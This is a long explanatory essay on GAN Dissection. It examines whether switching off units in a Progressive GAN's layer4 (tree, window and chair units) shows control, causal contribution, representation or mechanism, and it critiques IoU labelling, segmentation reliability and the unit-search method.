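# Does removing neurons from an image generator explain what they do, or only change its pictures?

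## What are the units of an image generator, and what could ablation tell us about them?

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined a neural network that generates pictures of churches. In one of its layers, they found units (internal variables) whose activity matches the trees in the pictures. When they switched off about twenty of these units, the trees thinned out or vanished while the buildings stayed. The units might be the part of the network that stands for trees, but they might also be one of many things that trees happen to depend on. In that case, the edit is a useful way to change pictures but does not yet explain much about the network.

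### Generative adversarial networks

The church network is the generator half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns the probability that x came from a collection of real images and not from the generator. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

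V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random vectors in the second. The first term is high when D gives real images high probabilities, the second when D gives generated images low ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They prove that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D returns one half for everything. Real networks come with no such guarantee, but the procedure works well in practice.

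Engineers discard the discriminator after training. The remaining generator never received a real photograph as input. It was trained on random vectors, and the photographs influenced it through the discriminator's feedback. Nobody supplied labels either, so if a unit in the generator matches trees, it arose as a by-product of training the network to make convincing pictures.

The generators that Bau and colleagues studied are Progressive GANs. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) began training with images of 4 by 4 pixels, then added layers in steps that each doubled the image's width and height. The early layers learn large-scale structure first and the later ones add finer detail, though all of them stay trainable to the end. Karras and colleagues trained a separate network for each category of the LSUN photograph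 collection, such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe the version they analysed. It takes a latent vector of 512 numbers and passes it through 15 convolutional layers to a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. (The 2018 paper counts 14, because it leaves out the last layer, which only converts to red, green and blue.) The layers have these sizes:

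| Layers | Grid | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 × 4 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8 × 8 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16 × 16 | 512 |
| 7–8 | 32 × 32 | 256 |
| 9–10 | 64 × 64 | 128 |
| 11–12 | 128 × 128 | 64 |
| 13–14 | 256 × 256 | 32 |
| 15 | 256 × 256 | 3 (the colour channels) |

Most of the tree and door experiments use layer4, an early layer where the picture is still an 8 by 8 grid.

### Units, featuremaps and the two interventions

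A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer. The layer applies the unit's learned filter at every position of its grid, which gives one number per position, or 64 numbers for a unit of layer4. This grid of numbers is the unit's featuremap for that image. Each position of layer4 corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture, though the edges blur because later layers mix neighbouring positions. A "tree unit" is one whose high values consistently fall on the patches that become trees. Bau and colleagues checked this with a separate program that labels the objects in an image.

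It helps to cut the generator in two at the layer of interest. Let h be everything up to and including that layer and f everything after it. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r),

where r is the featuremap of the whole layer: at layer4, 512 units times 64 positions, or 32,768 numbers. Now choose a set of units U and a set of positions P. Ablation sets the values of U at P to zero, leaves the rest of r alone, and runs f on the result. Insertion sets those values to a constant k instead. In 2018 Bau and colleagues took k to be the average value of the units at places where the object appears; in 2020 they used a high threshold that each unit exceeds only 1% of the time. Nobody retrains the network or touches its weights in either case. Bau and colleagues count a set of units as a cause of an object if the object appears under insertion and disappears under ablation.

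An ablation at layer4 changes the input to f but leaves h unchanged. It can therefore show how the second part of the generator responds to the units, but it gives no direct information about how the first part produced their values. Setting a unit to zero is also not the same as removing it. The activation function that Karras and colleagues use allows values somewhat below zero, so zero lies within a unit's possible range, and the later layers process it like any other number. Whether zero is neutral for a given unit has to be tested.

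### Why a generator's unit is not a detector

Researchers first looked for units that match objects in image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues study both classifiers and generators. Their classifier sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, and in its last convolutional layer they found that unit 150 is active on aeroplanes. On photographs from a different collection, a simple threshold on the unit's activity separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). It seems fair to call this unit an aeroplane detector, because the aeroplane is in the photograph whether or not the unit is active, and the unit can miss it or become active on something else.

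In a generator the order is reversed. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit in the kitchen generator that is active where lamp shades appear. It "is not detecting objects in the image", they write, because its activity comes before there is an image. The unit belongs to the computation that produces the lamp shade. (They nonetheless put this under the heading "Emergence of Object Detectors in a GAN", which shows how hard the classifier vocabulary is to shake off.)

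The reversal changes what a match between a unit and an object can mean. With a classifier, an experimenter can show it photographs with and without a tree and see how the unit responds. A generator takes no image as input, so the experimenter draws many latent vectors z, records r for each, and sees where trees appear in the output. The unit's activity and the tree both depend on z, so they can occur together for two reasons. Perhaps f uses the unit to make the tree, or perhaps h activates the unit exactly when other units will produce a tree, and f would produce the same tree without it.

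Ablation is a good way to tell these apart. The experimenter runs the generator twice with the same z, the same weights and the same values in every other unit of the layer, and changes only the units in question. Experiments in medicine or economics rarely come close to this much control. If the trees disappear, something about the altered units caused it, but it is hard to determine what.

### How the information is there, not whether

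We know without the experiment that layer4 contains information about trees, as Bau and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. The image is f(r), so anyone who has r and the rest of the network can compute the image and look for trees in it. The same is true of every other layer, and of the latent vector z, which determines the whole picture. A layer in which all 512 units contributed a little to every object would contain the information just as fully as one with a distinct group of tree units.

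Saying that a layer "represents" trees in the weakest sense of the word therefore settles very little. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the term, describes this sense, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. On that definition, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and every layer of the church generator represents trees.

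Bau and colleagues want to know how r encodes the information. On the web page that accompanies the work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) say a computer could draw a scene by composing it from objects it has learned, or by memorising an image and replaying one just like it. In the 2018 paper, they make the first possibility precise enough to test. They call a class of object explicitly represented if the units of a layer can be split into two groups, where the object's appearance at given positions depends mainly on the first group and is insensitive to the second. This is a strong condition, and ablating the first group tests only half of it. Testing the other half would require disturbing the remaining units and checking whether the object still appears.

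The definition also assumes that units are the right pieces to divide the layer into. They are convenient because the architecture supplies them, but r could just as well encode trees in a particular combination of values across all the units. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) argues that, for interventions on networks generally, the choice of components to intervene on is itself an experimental hypothesis, and the network's computation may not be divided the same way.

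### Four claims about tree units

Bau and colleagues move fairly freely between several descriptions of their result. They say that they quantify the causal effect of units by measuring how well interventions control the objects in the output, which makes cause and control sound like one thing. They use "representation" simply as a name for r, and also ask whether r explicitly represents a tree. And they hope to open a window on the generator's internal mechanisms. This looseness is common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) complains that in research on language models the same word, such as "mechanism" or "feature", can refer to different causal quantities in different papers, so that results are hard to compare. For the tree units it is worth keeping four claims apart:

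- Control: setting the units to chosen values changes the trees in the intended way.
- Causal contribution: in the unaltered generator, the units' activity makes a difference to whether a tree appears.
- Representation: the units' activity stands for trees, and not merely for something that goes with trees.
- Mechanism: there is a correct account of how h gives the units their values and how f turns those values into a picture of a tree.

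A unit can control a feature without contributing causally to it, because an intervention can put the unit into a state it never reaches by itself. Suppose a unit stays close to zero in all ordinary church pictures, but forcing it to a very high value adds trees. The unit would still have no part in the trees that the generator produces unaided. Ablation can mislead in a similar way. A unit might have nearly the same value in every picture, with or without trees, and the later layers might go wrong without it. Zeroing it would then remove trees, although its activity never determines whether a picture has them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed a similar problem in a real language model, where they could rewrite facts by editing layers other than those where the facts seemed to be stored.

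Units can contribute causally to trees without representing them, because drawing a tree depends on features that other things share. Suppose the twenty units govern rough green texture. Removing them would make trees disappear from church pictures, but it would also remove hedges and ivy, and the units would represent the texture rather than trees. In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed criteria for representation that explicitly require more than causal contribution. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states them, a pattern of activity represents a property if it correlates with the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for leaving out the third condition, which is also hard to apply to a generator because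 there is no existing picture for its units to misrepresent.

Units can represent something even if nobody knows the mechanism involved. Suppose the twenty units do stand for trees. We still wouldn't know how h computes from 512 random numbers that this church should have a tree to its left, or how f turns a few high values on an 8 by 8 grid into a trunk, branches and a plausible shadow. Bau and colleagues say in 2018 that their method leaves such questions open. They had found that switching on door units in the sky produces no door, and they did not know how the later layers suppress the signal.

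Establishing the strongest of these claims does not establish all the others. Someone could correctly explain how the generator makes trees and still be bad at removing them, for instance if other units take over when the usual ones are silenced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists among the field's current limitations that identifying a mechanism and confirming it with causal tests does not automatically bring reliable control of the behaviour.

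## How does network dissection decide that a unit matches trees?

Network dissection is the procedure that gives a unit its label. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed it for image classifiers, using photographs in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials. They measured how well the regions where a unit is active match the regions marked as, say, trees. A generator's pictures come without outlines, so Bau and colleagues had a second network draw them. Their procedure in 2018 runs as follows:

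1. Draw random latent vectors, run the generator on each, and keep both the image and the unit's featuremap. The scores for individual units come from samples of 1,000 images.
2. Run a segmentation network on each image. This is a network trained on annotated photographs to assign every pixel to a kind of thing. Theirs distinguishes 336 classes of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials.
3. Stretch the featuremap to the size of the image, so that the unit has a value at every pixel.
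4. Choose a threshold and mark the pixels where the unit exceeds it.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the tree pixels by computing their intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Do the same for every other concept, and label the unit with the concept that gets the highest IoU, provided it clears a minimum.

The score for a unit u and a concept c is

IoU(u, c) = E[ |A ∩ S| ] / E[ |A ∪ S| ],

where A is the set of pixels at which u exceeds its threshold, S is the set of pixels that the segmentation network assigns to c, the bars count pixels, and E averages over the random vectors. The averaging comes before the division, so activity in pictures without any trees still lowers the score.

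Suppose an image consists of 100 squares. The unit is active on 30 of them, trees cover 40, and 20 are in both groups. The union is 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 squares, so the IoU is 20/50 = 0.40. Two thirds of the active squares show trees, and the unit is active on half of the tree squares. Very different units can get the same score. A unit that is active on 16 squares, all of them trees, also has an IoU of 0.40 (16/40). So does a unit that is active on all 100 squares (40/100), although its activity carries no information about where the trees are. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the activation threshold was set.

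### Thresholds and cut-offs

In 2018 Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each pair of unit and concept, choosing the value that maximises the information quality ratio, I/H, on a separate set of images. I is the mutual information between two yes-or-no facts about a pixel (whether the unit is above its threshold, and whether the pixel is part of a tree), and H is the total uncertainty about the two facts together. The ratio is 1 if each fact determines the other and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. It is about 0.05 in the worked case and 0 for the unit that is active everywhere, so maximising it avoids thresholds low enough to make a unit active everywhere.

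In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule. Each unit has one threshold for all concepts, which it exceeds at 1% of positions.

In 2020, a label needed an IoU above 4%. In 2018, it needed an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75, meaning that the unit and the segmentation agreed on more than three quarters of the pixels. The 2020 minimum is low because a unit that is active on few pixels can't have a high IoU with something that fills many. If trees fill a fifth of all pixels, a unit active on 1% of pixels can reach at most 0.01/0.20 = 5%, even if every one of those pixels is a tree. A unit active on a random 1% would score just under 1%, so 4% is well above chance.

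With a floating threshold, an IoU of 0.05 can easily arise by chance. If the unit in the worked case were active on 30 random squares, it would hit 12 tree squares on average and score about 0.21. The accuracy condition would exclude it because it would agree with the segmentation on only 54% of squares. The original unit would also fail, with 70%. For small objects, the accuracy condition is easy to pass. If doors cover 2% of the pixels, a unit that is almost never active will pass it, but chance overlap cannot give an IoU above 0.02, so the IoU condition excludes the unit. Together the two conditions exclude most accidental matches, though they still admit weak matches.

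### Which units match, and in which layers

The best matches are far above the minimum. One unit in layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. Bau and colleagues point out that those tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, which makes it less likely that the unit merely follows one pattern of pixels. A unit in a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In layer3 of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in layer4 of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas.

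Object units are most common in the generator's middle layers. In the living-room network, the first convolutional layer has almost none, only two that tend to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 have many, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly match materials, edges and colours. In the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, layer5 matches the largest number of different objects and parts, with 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts. In their classifier, however, object units are most common in the last convolutional layer.

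Many units share a concept, so a label on one of them doesn't make it the only unit for that concept. For example, Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows fill more than 5% of the image with 800 in which they do not. They could predict with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window by checking whether the highest value of the kitchen generator's unit 314 anywhere in the featuremap exceeded 8.03. But the generator often makes large windows while unit 314 is inactive, and Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could produce those windows.

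### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement for all 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine paid workers looked at the pictures in which it was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Network dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and 104 of those labels matched the workers' word. Most of the others were closely related, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate.

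These are good results for the labeled units, but people did not agree on a word for 311 of the 512 units, about 61% of the layer. The figures of 154 and 149 exclude those 311 because Bau and colleagues started from the 201 units that people could describe.

People rejected five of the program's labels. They called one of these units a "sofa" unit because the 20 pictures they saw mostly had sofas in the highlighted patches. Over 1,000 pictures, the unit was active mostly on ceilings, so the program labeled it "ceiling". The program was arguably right, and the small sample misled the raters. In another 47 cases, people agreed on a description but the program had no confident label. One of these units is active on the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images. The program can only choose labels from the segmentation network's categories, and none of them covers letterbox bars.

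More generally, judging a unit only by its most active pictures can miss that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. On the three active pictures alone, "animal" fits as well as "pet". With IoU, however, "pet" scores 1, "animal" 0.5 and "dog" 0.67.

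They then tested 18 measures of fit on real units by either deleting half of a concept's labels at random or adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should drop in both cases. IoU dropped for 94% of units after the deletions and for nearly all units after the additions, whereas the share of active pictures that fit the label never dropped after the additions. IoU is a better check on network dissection than the human ratings that Bau and colleagues used to validate it, at least when the risk is that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation did even better on units whose function they knew, probably because a threshold discards information about how active a unit is.

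### How good is the segmentation network?

Every IoU for a generator unit measures agreement with a segmentation network, which is another neural network and makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that this network has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. These are averages over many classes, so it may be much better at common things like trees. Still, an IoU of 0.34 between a unit and "tables" could be lower or higher than the unit's match with what a person would call a table. If the segmentation network labels some desks as tables and the unit also activates on those desks, the IoU will be too high.

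Unrealistic images make the labels less reliable. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that produced distorted bedrooms, they found units that matched "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels came from the segmentation network, which had never been trained on such images. To filter out these units, Bau and colleagues ignored any unit if the pictures in which it was most active were statistically too far from real photographs. They also found that better generators have more units that match objects. They interpret this as a change in the generators, but some of the increase could occur because the segmentation network labels better pictures more accurately.

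### Are single units special?

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the activity at each position is 256 numbers, one per unit, so each unit is one axis of a 256-dimensional space. One could describe the same activity using 256 other perpendicular axes, each a mixture of all the units. If these mixtures matched visual concepts just as well, it would be a mistake to treat the units as the layer's natural parts.

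Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on an AlexNet that classifies photographs of places. They drew a random rotation Q, replaced the layer's activity r with Qr, and dissected the new axes as if they were units. The rotation loses no information, because the network gives exactly the same answers as before if the next layer first applies the inverse rotation. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. The number fell gradually as the rotation went from partial to full. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives the counts as 72 concepts for the original units and 18 for a random set of axes.

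This is strong evidence that the units of that classifier match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. It counts against one version of the view that networks spread each concept over the whole layer, in which any mixture of units would match concepts equally well. But some carefully chosen mixture might match trees better than any single unit, and a random rotation would be very unlikely to find it. The 18 remaining concepts also show that an axis can get a label even if the network never learned to use it as a separate part.

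The result may not hold for every network, either. Bau and colleagues trained a version of the same classifier with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activity in each layer. This version was slightly more accurate than the original (50.5% against 50.0%) but had markedly fewer concept units, possibly because the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether the church generator's tree units would lose their labels under rotation.

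### Do labels overstate selectivity?

A unit can match trees better than it matches anything else and still be a poor guide to whether a tree is there. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) make this objection to much of the work on classifiers in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. In AlexNet they found a unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed Monarch butterflies. A threshold that admits only those 60 photographs misses 95% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the set, and the unit had a value of exactly zero on 72 of them. At the lower threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold show something other than a Monarch.

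That last figure is less bad than it sounds. Monarchs make up fewer than two in a thousand of the photographs, so even a detector with a modest error rate would produce far more false alarms than hits. The missed butterflies are harder to explain. Gale and colleagues also looked at three units from other classifiers that had the highest network dissection scores for buses. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the units came close to a usual standard for a detector, and the 60 photographs that most activated one of them included no buses. The researchers conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with the object.

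The comparison isn't entirely fair to network dissection, which scores where in a picture a unit is active, while Gale and colleagues used one label for each whole photograph. They also did not test generators, though they noted the selective units in GANs and wanted to examine them. Unit 314 suggests that the objection would apply to generators too, at least in part. Its 78.2% accuracy is well above chance, but too low to tell reliably from its activity whether a kitchen has a window.

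Bau concedes in his thesis that single neurons are "not perfect matches for human-meaningful concepts" but replies that they match much better than arbitrary combinations of neurons. Both points are true, but the reply doesn't address how reliable the units are, since a unit can match trees better than arbitrary combinations do and still detect them unreliably. "Tree unit" is a reasonable name if it means only that the unit matches trees better than those combinations, but it misleads readers who take it to mean a reliable tree detector.

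Sampling adds another source of error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score measured on a sample can stray from its true value. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every one of C concepts stays below

√( log(2C/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of independent examples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 1,800 concepts, 1,000 such examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.075, which is more than the whole cut-off of 0.05. For a concept that occurs in few pictures, n is smaller and the bound is looser. (Pixels from the same picture are not independent, so a large number of pixels doesn't solve the problem.) This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors will usually be smaller. The table unit's 0.34 is safe by this standard, but a label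 that barely clears the cut-off could be an accident of the sample. Yan and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling on many resampled sets of images and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of a single word.

### From a label to a candidate

The label "tree" describes co-occurrence. Across the generator's pictures, the unit tends to be active where the segmentation network marks trees, and it matches trees better than any other concept on the list. This is some evidence that the unit represents trees, since a unit that did would normally show this pattern, but a unit for green texture could show it too. The label doesn't establish control or causal contribution, because nobody has changed the unit yet.

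Labels are still useful for deciding which units to change. In 2020 Bau and colleagues ranked the units of layer4 by their IoU with trees and switched off the top 20. In 2018 they used the IoU scores to start a search for the units with the largest average causal effect, which is how much more of an object appears when the units are forced on than when they are forced off.

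## What happens to the images when matched units are removed?

For a set of units U and a class of object c, Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect as

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where x_i is the picture after insertion and x_a the picture after ablation. The function s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over random vectors and positions. Doors fill much less of a church picture than trees do, so to make classes comparable they divide the result by E[s_c(x)], the amount of the object in the unaltered pictures.

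Suppose trees cover 20% of the unaltered pictures, 26% after insertion and 9% after ablation. The effect is 0.26 − 0.09 = 0.17, and the normalised effect is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. Of that 0.85, 0.30 comes from added trees and 0.55 from removed trees.

The total doesn't show how much of the effect comes from ablation and how much from insertion. A set of units that cuts the trees to 3% under ablation and does nothing under insertion scores 0.85, and so does a set that raises them to 37% under insertion and removes none under ablation. Since Bau and colleagues count units as a cause only if the object both appears when they are inserted and disappears when they are ablated, the two effects are better examined separately. For ablation, Bau and colleagues do this by reporting the share of an object's pixels that vanish.

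### The search for a set of units

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Instead, Bau and colleagues give each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 and adjust all 512 weights together. Under partial ablation a unit keeps the fraction 1 − α of its activity. Under partial insertion its value becomes αk + (1 − α)r, a mixture of the constant k and its own activity r. A weight of 0 therefore leaves the unit alone, and a weight of 1 gives the full intervention. The search works like this:

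1. Start each unit's weight at its IoU with the object divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so that the best match starts at 1.
2. Draw random vectors and positions on the grid. At half of the positions the object is present. At the other half it is absent, but would appear if every unit there took the value k.
3. Compute the effect δ and change the weights by gradient descent, which means small steps in the direction that lowers −δ + λ‖α‖₂. Push any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it.
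4. After many repetitions, keep the 20 largest weights and set the other 492 to zero.

Bau and colleagues added the size penalty λ‖α‖₂ because they wanted a minimal set of units, but it isn't very well suited to that purpose. ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it equals 1 for one unit at full weight and also for four units at half weight. The penalty therefore keeps the weights small without limiting the number of units. The set is small because the last step cuts it to 20 units, a number they fixed so that they could compare objects and generators on an equal basis. The search doesn't show that 20 is the number of units an object depends on.

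### Removing trees from churches

In the 2020 tree experiment, the best-documented removal, Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU alone, without the search. They switched off 20 units, just under 4% of layer4, and the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 random pictures. The pictures had fewer trees, and the remaining ones were smaller. Bau and colleagues report that the pictures looked about as realistic as before and that buildings did not change, except that walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

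In his thesis, Bau compares this to a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes the "mother neurons" from a patient's brain. Afterwards the patient can't describe his mother but still talks about the red dress she wore. The specificity of this effect would make the neurons interesting, because removing half the brain would also have stopped him from describing his mother.

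For the church generator, the evidence that removing the 20 units affected only trees is weaker than the evidence that it reduced them. The 2020 paper gives a percentage for trees, but for buildings it relies on a description and example pictures. The segmentation network can count other classes in the same pictures, so the paper could easily have reported how much grass, sky and building each ablation removed. If the units governed green texture in general, grass should have shrunk along with the trees, so a stable amount of grass would have been good evidence against that explanation.

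A comparison with 20 randomly chosen units would help too. Bau and colleagues made one for the units behind faulty images, and found that removing random units barely changed how realistic the pictures looked, but they report none for trees. Without it, the size of the tree effect is hard to judge, though it would be surprising if removing 20 random units could eliminate half the trees and leave the pictures realistic.

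Almost half of the tree pixels remain after the matched units are removed. The 2018 paper shows the same church pictures with 0, 5, 10 and 20 units removed, and the trees thin out gradually. Units lower in the ranking probably also contribute to the trees. Similarly, the kitchen generator often produces large windows while its window unit, unit 314, is inactive.

### Ranking by match or by effect

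A unit's IoU with trees depends on where the unit is active, not on how strongly later layers respond to it, so a unit could match trees closely but have little influence on them. Another might be active on only a few tree patches but have a large effect there. The best matches could also duplicate one another, so removing all of them would achieve little more than removing a few. Bau and colleagues introduced the search for these reasons, and in 2018 they plotted the effect of removing more and more tree units under both rankings.

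Ranking units by effect has an advantage for removing trees, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the plot measures. The ranking by IoU is better evidence about the generator, because it selects units using only co-occurrence in unaltered pictures, without any ablation. Ablating those units could therefore easily have failed to remove trees, which would have shown that the units merely accompany them. This makes the 53.3% figure a real test of the labels, and a similar figure would be less impressive for units that a search had selected for removing trees.

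### Chairs that only shrink and windows that become paintings

Some objects are much harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five kinds of object, then measured the effect of removing each set over 1,000 random pictures. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On the Units of GANs* that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

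They then removed window units from generators of five kinds of scene: conference rooms, churches, kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. Windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms. Some scenes kept smaller or fewer windows, and in others similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them.

If a painting replaces a window, the count of window pixels falls to zero, but there is still a framed rectangle on the wall. The removed units may have determined what kind of rectangle it was, while other units determined that there would be one. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports a similar substitution in a generator of faces. Removing a cluster of units associated with brown hair gave people blonde hair, and removing a cluster associated with blonde hair gave them brown hair. Those units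 seem to affect hair colour, so it would be misleading to conclude from the disappearance of brown hair that they produce hair.

The same experiments also show that a generator can compensate for losing some units but not others. When the researchers removed the units for both eyes and teeth, the faces had plausible closed-lip smiles but strange dark shapes around the eyes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* attributes the realism of most altered faces to adversarial training. This explanation can only be indirect, because the generator still had all its units when it was trained against the discriminator.

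### Why do the chairs stay?

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has not learned to produce that kind of scene without it. Chairs define a conference room, so the generator cannot leave them out. Building codes require windows in bedrooms, and the generator "seems to have caught on to that pattern".

The part about building codes is weak, because the generator learned from photographs. The law may require a bedroom to have a window, but a photograph can easily show the opposite wall. The number of training photographs that show a window should matter instead. The general idea is more plausible. If nearly every training picture contains chairs, the later layers could learn to draw chairs by default in anything that looks like a conference room, without any signal from layer4. They would then still draw chairs after the chair units were switched off.

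A more mundane explanation is that chairs depend on more than 20 units. In the living-room generator, 65 units of layer4 match sofas, so a limit of 20 would leave more than two thirds of them in place. For the conference-room generator, figures in Bau's thesis show units that match "seat", "chair" and "swivel chair" as separate classes. If the search targets only "chair", it does not directly select for units that produce what the segmentation network calls a seat. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) describes a case in which removing the 20 top-ranked units did not eliminate a fault in the images, because several units produced the same fault and the top 20 did not include all of them.

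Both explanations could be true, since an object that appears in every picture might come to depend on many units for that reason. But they predict different results if more units are removed. An experimenter could treat the three chair classes as one, rank the units, and remove 20, 40, 80 and then 160 of them, counting each class's pixels in new pictures each time. The chairs should disappear while people, walls and curtains mostly remain if they merely depend on many units, but they should persist until the rest of the room is unrecognizable if the later layers draw them by default.

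Removing many units damages everything in the images. When *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* removed increasing numbers of units from layer 6 of Progressive GANs, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose exponentially. The loss of chairs after removing 160 units would therefore mean little unless it were compared with the loss of chairs after removing 160 random units, and after removing 160 units that match something else.

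Changing the training data would test the role of choice more directly. One could train the same kind of generator on several collections of conference-room photographs in which 0%, 10% or 50% of the rooms have no chairs. If choice matters, removing 20 units should remove more of the chairs as rooms without chairs become more common. A simpler preliminary check could use the nine cases from Bau and colleagues, who removed five kinds of object from conference rooms and windows from four other kinds of scene. For each case, one could compare the share of pixels removed with how often the object occurs in the training photographs. Nine cases can't settle the matter, but if common objects were no harder to remove than rare ones, that would be evidence against the idea that choice matters.

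### One segmentation network for labels and scores

The segmentation network that labels the units also measures whether the objects have disappeared. If it labels ivy as trees, some ivy units will get the label "tree" and removing them will count as removing trees, so the two measurements would agree even though both were wrong.

If the network misses a tenth of the tree pixels in every picture, altered or not, the measured percentage removed is still correct. But errors that ablation makes more common distort it. Suppose trees cover 20% of the total picture area and the network finds 90% of them, or 18% of the total. After a measured drop of 53.3%, it finds about 8.4%. If it recognises only 60% of the thinned-out trees, they really cover 14%, and the true drop is 30%. These numbers are invented, but the concern is plausible because Bau and colleagues found that the network gives spurious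 labels on distorted pictures.

The published examples show trees thinning and disappearing, so the effect is not an artefact of the segmentation network, although its exact size might be. The size could be checked with a second network trained on different data, or by people who mark the trees without knowing which pictures have been altered.

Another weakness of the search is that its objective measures only the target object. Suppose ablating one set of units removes windows and leaves everything else alone, while ablating another removes just as many windows and also turns the walls grey. If the two sets do equally well under insertion and have the same weights, they get the same score. Including insertion in the score gives some protection, because units that only keep the picture coherent are unlikely to produce windows when forced on. But δ is a sum, so a large effect under ablation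 can make up for a small one under insertion. Subtracting a penalty for changes in all the other classes would fix this, and the segmentation network already provides the data to compute it.

### Units chosen for their effect

Units that a search picks for their effect will tend to have an effect. There is little danger that the result depends on accidents of the sample, which would be the main danger in many sciences, because the generator can produce as many new pictures as needed and the search draws new ones as it runs.

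There are so many possible sets of units that a search might find one that removes windows even if the layer had no distinct window units. Bau and colleagues could test this by running the search on a randomly rotated version of the layer, as they did in 2017 when labeling a classifier's units. They could also restrict the search to units with a low IoU for windows. If either search removed windows as effectively as the original, we would learn very little from the removal about units that match windows.

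The experiments on the scene classifier in the 2020 paper are stricter in this respect. Bau and colleagues ranked the units of its last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts in the training photographs, then tested the effect of removing units on held-back photographs. Removing the top 20 lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Removing the other 492 lowered it only to 77.7%. So the classifier needs the 20 units for this task and is almost as accurate with them alone. For trees, they report only the effect of removing the matched units. Keeping only those units would be difficult to test on a generator, since 20 tree units could hardly produce the rest of the scene, such as a recognisable church.

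### Control and causal contribution

The removals are good evidence of control, within limits. Someone who wants fewer trees can switch off the same 20 units in any church picture and expect, on average, to lose about half of the tree pixels. Choosing the units by search doesn't weaken this claim, because a person editing pictures of conference rooms only needs the windows to go and nothing else to change. The missing counts for other objects are a more serious gap, because that person needs to know about side effects. The control is also coarse. Switching off units thins the trees without reliably removing all of them, and it hardly removes chairs at all.

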